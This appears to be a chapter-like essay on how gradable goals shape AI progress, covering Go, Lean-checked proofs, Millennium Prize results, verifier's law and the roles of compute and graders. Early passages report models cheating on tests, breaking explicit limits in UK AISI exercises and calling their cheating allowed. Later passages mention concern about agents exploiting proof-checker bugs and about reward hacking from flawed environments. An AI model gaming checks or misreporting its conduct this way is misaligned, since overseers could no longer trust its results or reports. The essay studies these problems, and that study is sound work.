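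| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The small differences may not mean much. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for most of the gap between Astra and the Claude models. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for one scenario to explain. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheated least, so more capable models do not necessarily cheat more. This is compatible with the Qwen team's claim about fixed graders, because the two companies may have achieved their low rates by repeatedly improving their graders.

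A low rate on one test does not guarantee a low rate on another. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity exercises with explicit limits on what they could do. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports how often each model tried to cheat in 475 runs. The rate was 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the three successive OpenAI models showed no clear improvement. These figures cannot be compared directly with Gray Swan's because the models were older and the tasks were different.

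Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. AISI found that models did not always admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, and AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules, as Astra may have when it used a chess engine. A record of the agent's actions, like the one the Qwen team's monitor reads, is better evidence of what happened, but someone still has to decide which actions the rules permitted.

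## Games and formal proofs, where success can be stated exactly

Go and formal mathematics have objectives that are about as exact as people can make them. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine who has won any finished game, so a computer can score millions of games without a reviewer or a rubric. Similarly, when mathematicians write theorems and proofs in a formal language, a computer can check every step.

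### Go with and without human games

DeepMind first trained a network for its Go program, AlphaGo, to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players. The network got 57% of the moves right. It then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A second network learned from such games to estimate who was winning, and during a match a search program used both networks to look ahead. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

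AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, learned without any human games. It began by playing random moves against itself. Before each move it searched ahead, which usually found a better move than its network's first choice. The network then trained to predict the move the search had chosen and the winner of the game. As the network improved, the search improved too and gave the network better moves to learn from. AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

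| Program | Learned from | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Human games, then self-play | Several months | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million games against itself | 3 days | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger version | 29 million games against itself | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games against itself | 9 hours | Beat the chess program Stockfish with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |

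The nine hours are a little misleading, because AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 specialized chips. One chip would have needed about five years.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than AlphaGo, so the 100–0 score doesn't measure how much human games had held AlphaGo back. DeepMind found that each of two changes to the network's design added about 600 rating points, enough to win about 97% of games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because its design was nearly the same as AlphaGo Zero's, though it started from human games and used some hand-written features. AlphaGo Zero clearly beat it, but Master had already beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games had not kept it at a human level.

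DeepMind also trained a network of the same type as AlphaGo Zero's, but only to imitate human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. Human games seem to limit a system that only imitates them, as they limited the small chess models trained on Lichess games, but they seem to serve more as a head start for a system that goes on to practise against an exact reward.

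An exact reward doesn't guarantee that a system will play well in every position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which learned much as AlphaZero did and plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to lose a large ring of stones, and people could learn to use the same method. KataGo's rewards had been correct, but its training had probably included too few positions of this kind.

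An earlier attack by the same group depended on how the score was counted. It got KataGo to pass too soon and won under the literal rules that computers use. Human players would have agreed that the attacker's leftover stones were dead and given KataGo the game. So even in Go, the winner can depend on whether players use the written rule or the customary one.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians and uses it mainly for Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has checked.

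Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of an odd number is odd. The definition is that n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The proof has to supply a number that plays the role of k for n²:

n² = (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

so 2k² + 2k will do. Lean checks that each step follows from a fixed set of rules or from a theorem it has already accepted, and that the last expression has the form the definition requires. If the author had written 2k² + k by mistake, Lean would have rejected the proof.

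In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid. A person who trusts the kernel doesn't have to read the proof, only the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on.

The kernel is software and can have bugs, but the repairs have been to the programs that apply the rules, not to the rules themselves. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that one of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that the mathematics it accepts is consistent if standard set theory is consistent.

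### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Its statement in Lean's Mathlib library takes about one line: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

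On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with Anthropic's Claude. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted, so no one had to decide whether Alpöge had stated it properly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced this statement. It was written before there was any proof, so it could not have been worded to suit one. The communities put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the result.

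The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the proof separately and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an author could otherwise add the conclusion as an assumption. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Its theorem statements were identical to the original's, so Rubinstein could check it the same way.

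None of this required anyone to understand the proof. On the day of its release, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked it as the least "digested" of three new results and expected digestion to take some time (Tao (2026), *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Two days later, Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. The formal statement covered only whether the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true. Mathematicians also want to know why, but no Lean statement can require an explanation that people can follow.

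### Proofs of the wrong statement

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The false version covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it.

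A mistake that makes a theorem false is fairly safe, because the lack of a proof will reveal the mistake. Making a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because a system can then prove it and appear to have succeeded.

That happened in 2025 with problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had described the problem in three papers but left out a condition in two of them. Boris Alexeev gave the version without the condition to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, which found a proof within hours and wrote it in Lean. The proof was correct, but this version turned out to follow easily from a known theorem, and the proof did not settle the harder version with the condition. The error was in Erdős's own statement of the problem, so even a faithful translation into Lean would have kept it.

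Translation errors are also common. miniF2F is a widely used set of 488 mathematics problems, mostly from school competitions, written in both ordinary language and Lean. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh asked models to translate each problem into Lean and then prove it. Earlier work had reported success rates of 97% for translating and 69% for proving, which multiply to about 67%, but the best combination of models achieved only 36%. The researchers traced much of the shortfall to mismatches between the ordinary-language and Lean versions, which affected more than half of the problems. After they corrected these, the best result was 70%.

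A formal proof can also prove something other than what its readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and according to Xena, 290 theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily think it did.

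Reading the statement can itself be a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The post argues that the ability of Axiom's system to prove the statement is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is evidence against some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a definition loose enough to cover extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that kind of mistake.

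### What the Navier–Stokes prize asked for

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some moment. The main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force such as gravity.

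*Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the institute's current copy of a text Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, sets out the official problem. A solver must prove any one of four statements. Under A and B, a smooth solution always exists when there is no outside force. Under C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force have no smooth solution. A and C concern unlimited space, while B and D concern a pattern that repeats in every direction. Fefferman offers four options to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem."

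A and C could both be true, because a flow might blow up under a suitable force but never without one. A solver could then win the prize by proving C without settling A.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of C and D. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof. In OpenAI's main theorem, the fluid starts at rest, so all of its motion comes from a force that the proof constructs.

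Most groups had been looking for a blowup that arises from the fluid itself. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the force a loophole and quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre as saying, "The most important problem is unsolved." Later that month, *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) showed that OpenAI's construction needs its force right up to the blowup. The force can't be zero throughout any region around that point, however small, so nobody could solve the unforced problem by gradually removing it.

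Calling option C a "loophole" seems a bit unfair, since the official text lists it as one of four equal choices and two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent years working on blowups with a force. Córdoba points out that every known fluid is subject to some outside force. Still, Fefferman's remark about the heart of the problem suggests that the force was meant as a convenience, and it turned out to change the question.

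The mismatch lasted only about ten weeks. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, with heavy use of AI, released a proof of blowup with no outside force. As Tao describes it, they computed an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. This is the stronger result, because option C allows a force of zero. Specialists had noticed the gap at once and could say exactly what was missing, which users of a flattering chatbot usually can't do.

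The official text also left out a condition by mistake. An erratum adds that in the repeating version, the pressure must repeat too. Without this condition, a fluid at rest could start moving as a single block with no outside force if the pressure fell steadily in one direction without end.

The Clay Mathematics Institute wanted more from a Navier-Stokes solution than any formal statement covers. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the prize problems as challenges meant to lead to new structures and methods, and expresses hope for "waves of new human understanding" from the September result. Days before that result, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. A proof of blowup would not radically change weather forecasting, so much of the problem's value was in what people would learn by solving it.

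### What helps besides an exact goal

People could state the rules of Go exactly long before any program played it well, and the Riemann hypothesis stood for 167 years. In both cases the specification stayed the same while algorithms and computing power improved. An exact goal was not enough, and three other features of these fields helped.

Failed attempts take little time. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that its agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and that writing and checking it in Lean took 17 more hours. Retries are much more useful when the checker makes almost no mistakes. Suppose each attempt at a theorem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Ten thousand independent attempts then have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof. But if the checker accepts one wrong proof in a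 thousand, it will also pass about ten wrong ones, and somebody will have to sort through them to find a correct one.

Systems in these fields can get almost unlimited practice. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 80 years would play about 292,000. AlphaZero played 150 times as many in nine hours, always against an opponent of its own strength. In mathematics, developers can generate practice problems by having a model translate existing ones into Lean. DeepMind trained AlphaProof, which helped to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, on millions of such translations. Many were probably wrong, but they were still usable for practice because Lean can correctly check a proof of a mistranslated problem. People translated the competition problems by hand because those translations had to match the originals.

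Finally, these problems consist entirely of symbols. A Go program trains on the same game it will play in a match, but a robot trained in a simulator may meet real floors that are more slippery than the simulated ones, and it can't undo breaking a real vase. Even the Navier–Stokes proofs are exact only about the equations. Water can't flow infinitely fast, so the equations stop describing it at some point before the blowup.

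## Whether progress follows what can be graded

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work. Several researchers conclude that AI becomes good at whatever developers can grade, and that it will become good at other work only when there are better graders. If they are right, specification may now limit AI more than computing power or algorithms do.

### What would make specification the constraint

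Specification is the main limit on performance if improving only the graders and data would help more than improving algorithms or adding compute without changing the graders and data. Comparing these improvements requires a common unit, because halving a grader's mistakes can't be compared directly with doubling the number of chips. Money is a reasonable unit, since a lab can compare how much performance would improve if it spent its next $10 million on chips, on algorithm research, or on graders and data.

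Published experiments usually test only one side of the comparison. The Qwen team's monitor raised the share of clean solutions by 20 percentage points, but the team did not try spending the same money on longer training.

The inputs also depend on one another. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how fast a lab improves its software:

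pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and AI, and compute means the computing power available for experiments. Doubling labour alone multiplies the pace by 1.46, doubling compute alone multiplies it by 1.37, and doubling both multiplies it by 2. More of either input always helps, so neither is a strict bottleneck. Graders do not appear in the formula because labour and compute produce them, so a shortage of graders may be a shortage of people who can write good ones.

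### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can invent a new diet, but it would take years to find out whether it works.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is highly verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and checks can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. Training then consists of many small adjustments, each based on good information. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable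 problem that meets all five conditions.

One problem that is easy to grade is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can quickly measure any proposed arrangement, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon gets a slightly better score. Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly generates and tests candidate solutions, has improved on known answers to problems like this.

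Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, makes a similar argument from the history of computing in *Verifiability*. He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down the job's rules, and that the best predictor now is whether a neural network can practise the job. Practice requires an environment that can be reset after each attempt, allows many attempts, and rewards them automatically. For other jobs, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills learned elsewhere carry over.

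Karpathy had been more pessimistic in August 2024. He called the reward models of the time "just a vibe check" and said nobody had convincingly used true rewards to train a language model on open-ended problems at scale (quoted in Willison, 2024). A month later OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained on problems with checkable answers.

Scale AI, which sells training data, made the strongest version of this argument at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The abstract of its *New Frontier of AI* describes progress as "increasingly bottlenecked by verification asymmetry", with rapid gains in mathematics and code but limited gains in research planning and strategy. Scale AI also offers environments for reinforcement learning, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

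Its evidence is mixed. One finding was that AI agents could complete only about 2.5% of a set of real freelance jobs in 2025, but the agents have improved since. Another was that leading models were often wrong on Humanity's Last Exam. The best score was 8% in early 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, working with tools, in November 2026. The exam has an answer key, so Wei would have predicted this rise. A third finding fits the argument less well. Misreading the image caused between 70% and 80% of failures on a test of agents that work with images, although developers can grade image reading quite easily.

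### How far the law holds

The best current comparison comes from METR. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a task models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. On tasks that are mostly software, this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

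METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models were improving at this kind of work too. On test design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

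OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmark scores imply models can complete tasks 33 times as long as those they complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Part of this difference may come from the calculation, which converts a general capability score into a task length. Office work also differs from benchmarks in ways other than how easy it is to grade. For example, an employee's request may depend on an unfamiliar program or on what was said in a meeting.

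The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports Wei's forecast but raises a doubt about the fifth condition. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so a nearly correct proof scores no higher than a hopeless one. Wei answers that developers can average pass-or-fail results over many problems. Averaging works for training on thousands of theorems, but not for ranking failed attempts at a single theorem. However, an AI system can break a long proof into smaller claims and check each separately.

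Guessing a password is different because there are no smaller claims to check. People agree on what counts as success, and a computer can test many guesses quickly and without error. But a wrong guess gives no hint about a better one, so practice does not help. An exact final check is therefore much more useful if the system can also tell when it is getting closer. Tasks that are easier to check do tend to be easier to train for, but "proportional" seems too strong a word for the relationship.

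### Other reasons why code and mathematics lead

Labs also train hardest on the subjects that have improved most. According to MarketNews's summary of a later interview, Karpathy added that a model's ability at a task depends both on whether the task can be checked and on how much attention the lab gave it. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's figures from early 2026, notes that these figures mostly cover coding, where the labs concentrate their efforts.

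Chess shows that a perfect grader is of little use to a model that isn't trained with it. The winner of a game is easy to determine, and chess programs have been superhuman for decades. Yet when GPT-6 Astra relied on its own reasoning against a strong chess program, it lost all five games, probably because OpenAI had little reason to train a general-purpose model on chess.

But labs' attention is partly a result of easy grading. Dubach points out in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that checkable fields attract more training environments, the simulated workspaces where models practise and are scored. If labs focus on code because tests are available, easy grading speeds up progress partly by drawing their attention. If they focus on it because programmers pay well for help, easy grading explains less of the progress. Both reasons seem to matter, and public data cannot show how much each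 contributes.

Programmers and mathematicians have also published much of their work. Public code comes with bug reports, corrections and discussions of what went wrong, while most business strategy is planned in private. GPT-4 could already write useful programs in 2023, before labs commonly used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The way people measure progress also biases the evidence towards the law. Wei cites AI having solved most benchmarks, but also observes that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it didn't meet the first four conditions. Benchmarks are therefore drawn from tasks that are easy to check. AI could improve just as fast at a task that is hard to check, such as giving career advice, and no benchmark would show it.

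Even numerical measures of progress may not be comparable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. The measurements don't establish that going from one-hour to 27-hour programming tasks is a bigger advance than going from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", although it sounds like one. METR's results show that models are currently better at coding than at designing tests, but they are much weaker evidence that models are improving faster at coding.

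### More compute or more graded practice

OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 come close to allowing a fair test. Some had nearly the same pre-training but different amounts of reinforcement learning, and one had stronger pre-training instead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed them in a December 2026 essay. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of that essay. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

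| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 was larger and had a clearly lower loss, but it scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. At that time, practice with graders seems to have raised performance more than extra pre-training did. Similarly, Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

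Graders cannot account for all of the gains in o1 and o3, because these models also spend far more computation on each answer. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, attributes much of the recent speed-up in AI progress to long chains of reasoning, which models learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates that speed-up to April 2024 and finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since then. The index consists of benchmarks that people know how to grade, so it would tend to favour models trained on gradable tasks.

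The balance may have shifted since. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies how AI improves with scale, suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured the loss. METR found that the loss has fallen roughly 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, but that the capability index has not sped up nearly as much. This could mean that pre-training was no longer the main limit, or that a given drop in loss does not always raise the index by the same number of points.

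### What happens when reinforcement learning gets expensive

OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models suggest that reinforcement learning uses extra compute inefficiently. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, giving o1 about 100 times as much compute to think with raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take about 10,000 times the compute.

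This was practical at first because reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the compute used for pre-training. By mid-2025, a chart from the company xAI suggested that it had used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its model Grok 4. If each uses 1 unit of compute, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. On this view, the gains that needed little extra compute were nearly over, and compute would limit progress however good the graders were.

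However, the charts do not show whether OpenAI added new tasks as it added compute. Models stop learning from tasks they always solve, so more training on the same tasks eventually achieves little. A shortage of good tasks would therefore produce the same disappointing curve as a weakness in reinforcement learning itself.

*METR Time Horizons* estimated that the length of tasks that AI models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a larger share of spending. Growth had not slowed by late 2026. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

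### Better algorithms, some of which are better data

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, rather than compute or graders, has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting reinforcement learning. A reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

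Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So a lab could be short of compute even if its final training runs are fairly small.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates about six times less. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates between 16 and 60 times less, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. MIRI's figure includes improvements made after pre-training, such as better reinforcement learning.

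Much of what is called algorithmic progress may not be algorithmic in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the measure counts any saving in compute, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data, and calls the term a bit of a misnomer. Suppose a lab removes junk from its training text, adds worked solutions to hard problems and corrects its faulty tests. If its next model then needs half as much compute to reach the same score, the saving counts as algorithmic progress, though the lab improved only the specification.

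Some of the gains are clearly algorithmic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes one large gain to the transformer, the network design that replaced an older type in 2017 and 2018, and another to a 2022 correction in how labs balanced model size against the amount of text. None of these estimates gives separate shares for data and algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough guess that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of progress, but it counts spending on data separately, so the figure is not directly comparable with the others. Kaplan's claim therefore weakens the case for raw compute more than the case for specification.

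Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a network design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A lab would credit most of that gain to the design, although it appeared only because compute had grown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a close link between compute and the length of task that AI can complete, partly because both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. But anything else that grew at a steady rate over those years would fit just as well, possibly including the supply of good training tasks.

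### Does a lab notice a shortage of graders?

If graders were a strict limit, extra research effort would achieve little unless it went into building more graders. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to test how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but then removed most of the important evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it.

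Tadepalli thinks AI deserves less than half the credit, because Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more compute for experiments as its researchers became more productive. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the speed-up as evidence against the strongest claims that compute limits research, but expects that compute could still limit it later.

These results also count against the idea that a shortage of graders was holding Anthropic back in every area. AI may have been writing many of the new graders, in which case AI could relieve the shortage. But METR measured the speed-up with the capability index, which consists of gradable tasks. If poor graders were holding models back in strategy or research planning, the index would hardly show it.

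### Making more work gradable

Wei argues that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Someone with an answer key can mark a competition problem at a glance, and a good set of tests can check a program faster than anyone could read it. The saving depends on how often developers reuse the preparation:

cost per graded attempt = preparation cost / number of attempts + cost of running the check

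Suppose an engineer earning $100 an hour spends ten hours writing tests. If the tests are used to grade 10,000 attempts, they cost 10 cents per attempt. Paying the same engineer to spend ten minutes reading each attempt would cost about $17 per attempt. So even expensive tests may be worth writing if a model is trained on them many times.

Preparation helps much less when the result takes years to appear. A dietician can decide beforehand which illnesses to count, but still has to wait to see who falls ill. Developers could grade the diet sooner with a blood test taken after a month, but that would replace the intended task with a proxy.

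Large labs seem able to afford training environments. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's essay, Anthropic runs thousands of them. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. A lab with 3,000 environments could spend roughly $46,000 on each for the same total. It could also reuse the environments for its next model, but it would have to buy the compute again.

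Labs may find it harder to get good environments than to get more of them. Kaplan warns that intensive training can amplify bad behaviour if even one environment's reward is flawed, and links some recent incidents to faulty environments. A lab that doubles its environments without improving its checks may therefore add many new ways for a model to earn undeserved rewards.

### Reward functions written by AI

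Language models can do some of this work. An influential early example was *Eureka* (2023), by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues at Nvidia and several universities. They gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the code of the simulated environment, and asked it to write 16 reward functions. They then used a standard algorithm to train a robot with each one. GPT-4 received a summary of how training had gone with the best one and wrote 16 new versions. The cycle continued for five rounds.

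Eureka's rewards did better than rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The experts were the researchers who had designed the environments. It isn't clear that they tried nearly as many versions as Eureka did, so the result may partly reflect a difference in effort.

People defined success for Eureka by supplying a separate measure for each task, such as how fast a robot was running, and Eureka used that measure to choose the best of its 16 attempts. Eureka used GPT-4 to work out which hints would help a robot learn to run. That skill is valuable, since Booth's participants often went wrong by adding hints to a goal they already had, but it applies only after someone has written down the goal.

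DrEureka, a 2024 successor, applied the idea to real robots. It also had the language model decide how to vary friction and other physical conditions in the simulator, so that what a robot learned there would also work in the real world. One robot dog learned to balance and walk on a yoga ball.

Scale AI has tried something similar for written answers. It creates "dynamic rubrics" during training by comparing a model's answers and asking what makes some better than others. The company reports that these rubrics work better than fixed ones written by people and reduce reward hacking among high-scoring answers. Similarly, the practitioners in Shankar's study discovered some of their criteria only once they had outputs to grade.

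Writing a grader for a new kind of ability remains difficult, as METR's test-design task showed, though the newest models did better at it.

### When the grader makes the same mistakes

An AI-written grader may also share the errors of the model it grades. Suppose a model gets 20% of true-or-false questions wrong, and a second model with the same error rate marks its answers. If their mistakes are independent, the second model accepts a fifth of the wrong answers, so 4% of all answers are wrong but accepted. If the second model shares three-quarters of the first model's mistakes, that figure rises to 15%.

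When a model and its grader share a mistake, training reinforces it, because the grader accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help the model correct the mistake. The problem may grow as models improve, since Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

Shared errors do less damage when the grade depends on something outside both models. GPT-4 could misunderstand how a robot should move its legs, but the simulator would still show that the robot had fallen over. A model that misreads a request may write a wrong program and wrong tests to match, but running the tests will still show whether the program crashes. A model judging a business plan can look for contradictions and check facts, but until someone tries to sell the product, it has only its own prediction of whether customers will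 buy it.

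## Whether skill gained on gradable tasks carries over to the rest

If practising code and mathematics also makes a model good at business, it may not matter much that nobody can write a test suite for a business plan. The more widely skill transfers to other tasks, the fewer tasks people need to specify well.

Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of contract negotiations, and practice with a good negotiation grader would raise that to 70%. If training on code and mathematics alone raises it to 60%, building the negotiation grader adds only 10 points. If that training raises it only to 35%, the grader adds 35 points. So when people disagree about whether a lack of good graders limits AI, their disagreement is often about how much skill carries over from gradable tasks.

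### Toner's two questions

Helen Toner argued in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025) that AI progress over the next couple of years would depend heavily on two questions. The first was where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers could automatically grade answers to hard problems. The second was how much improvement on such tasks would carry over to others. She argued that rapid progress would continue only if at least one of the answers was favourable.

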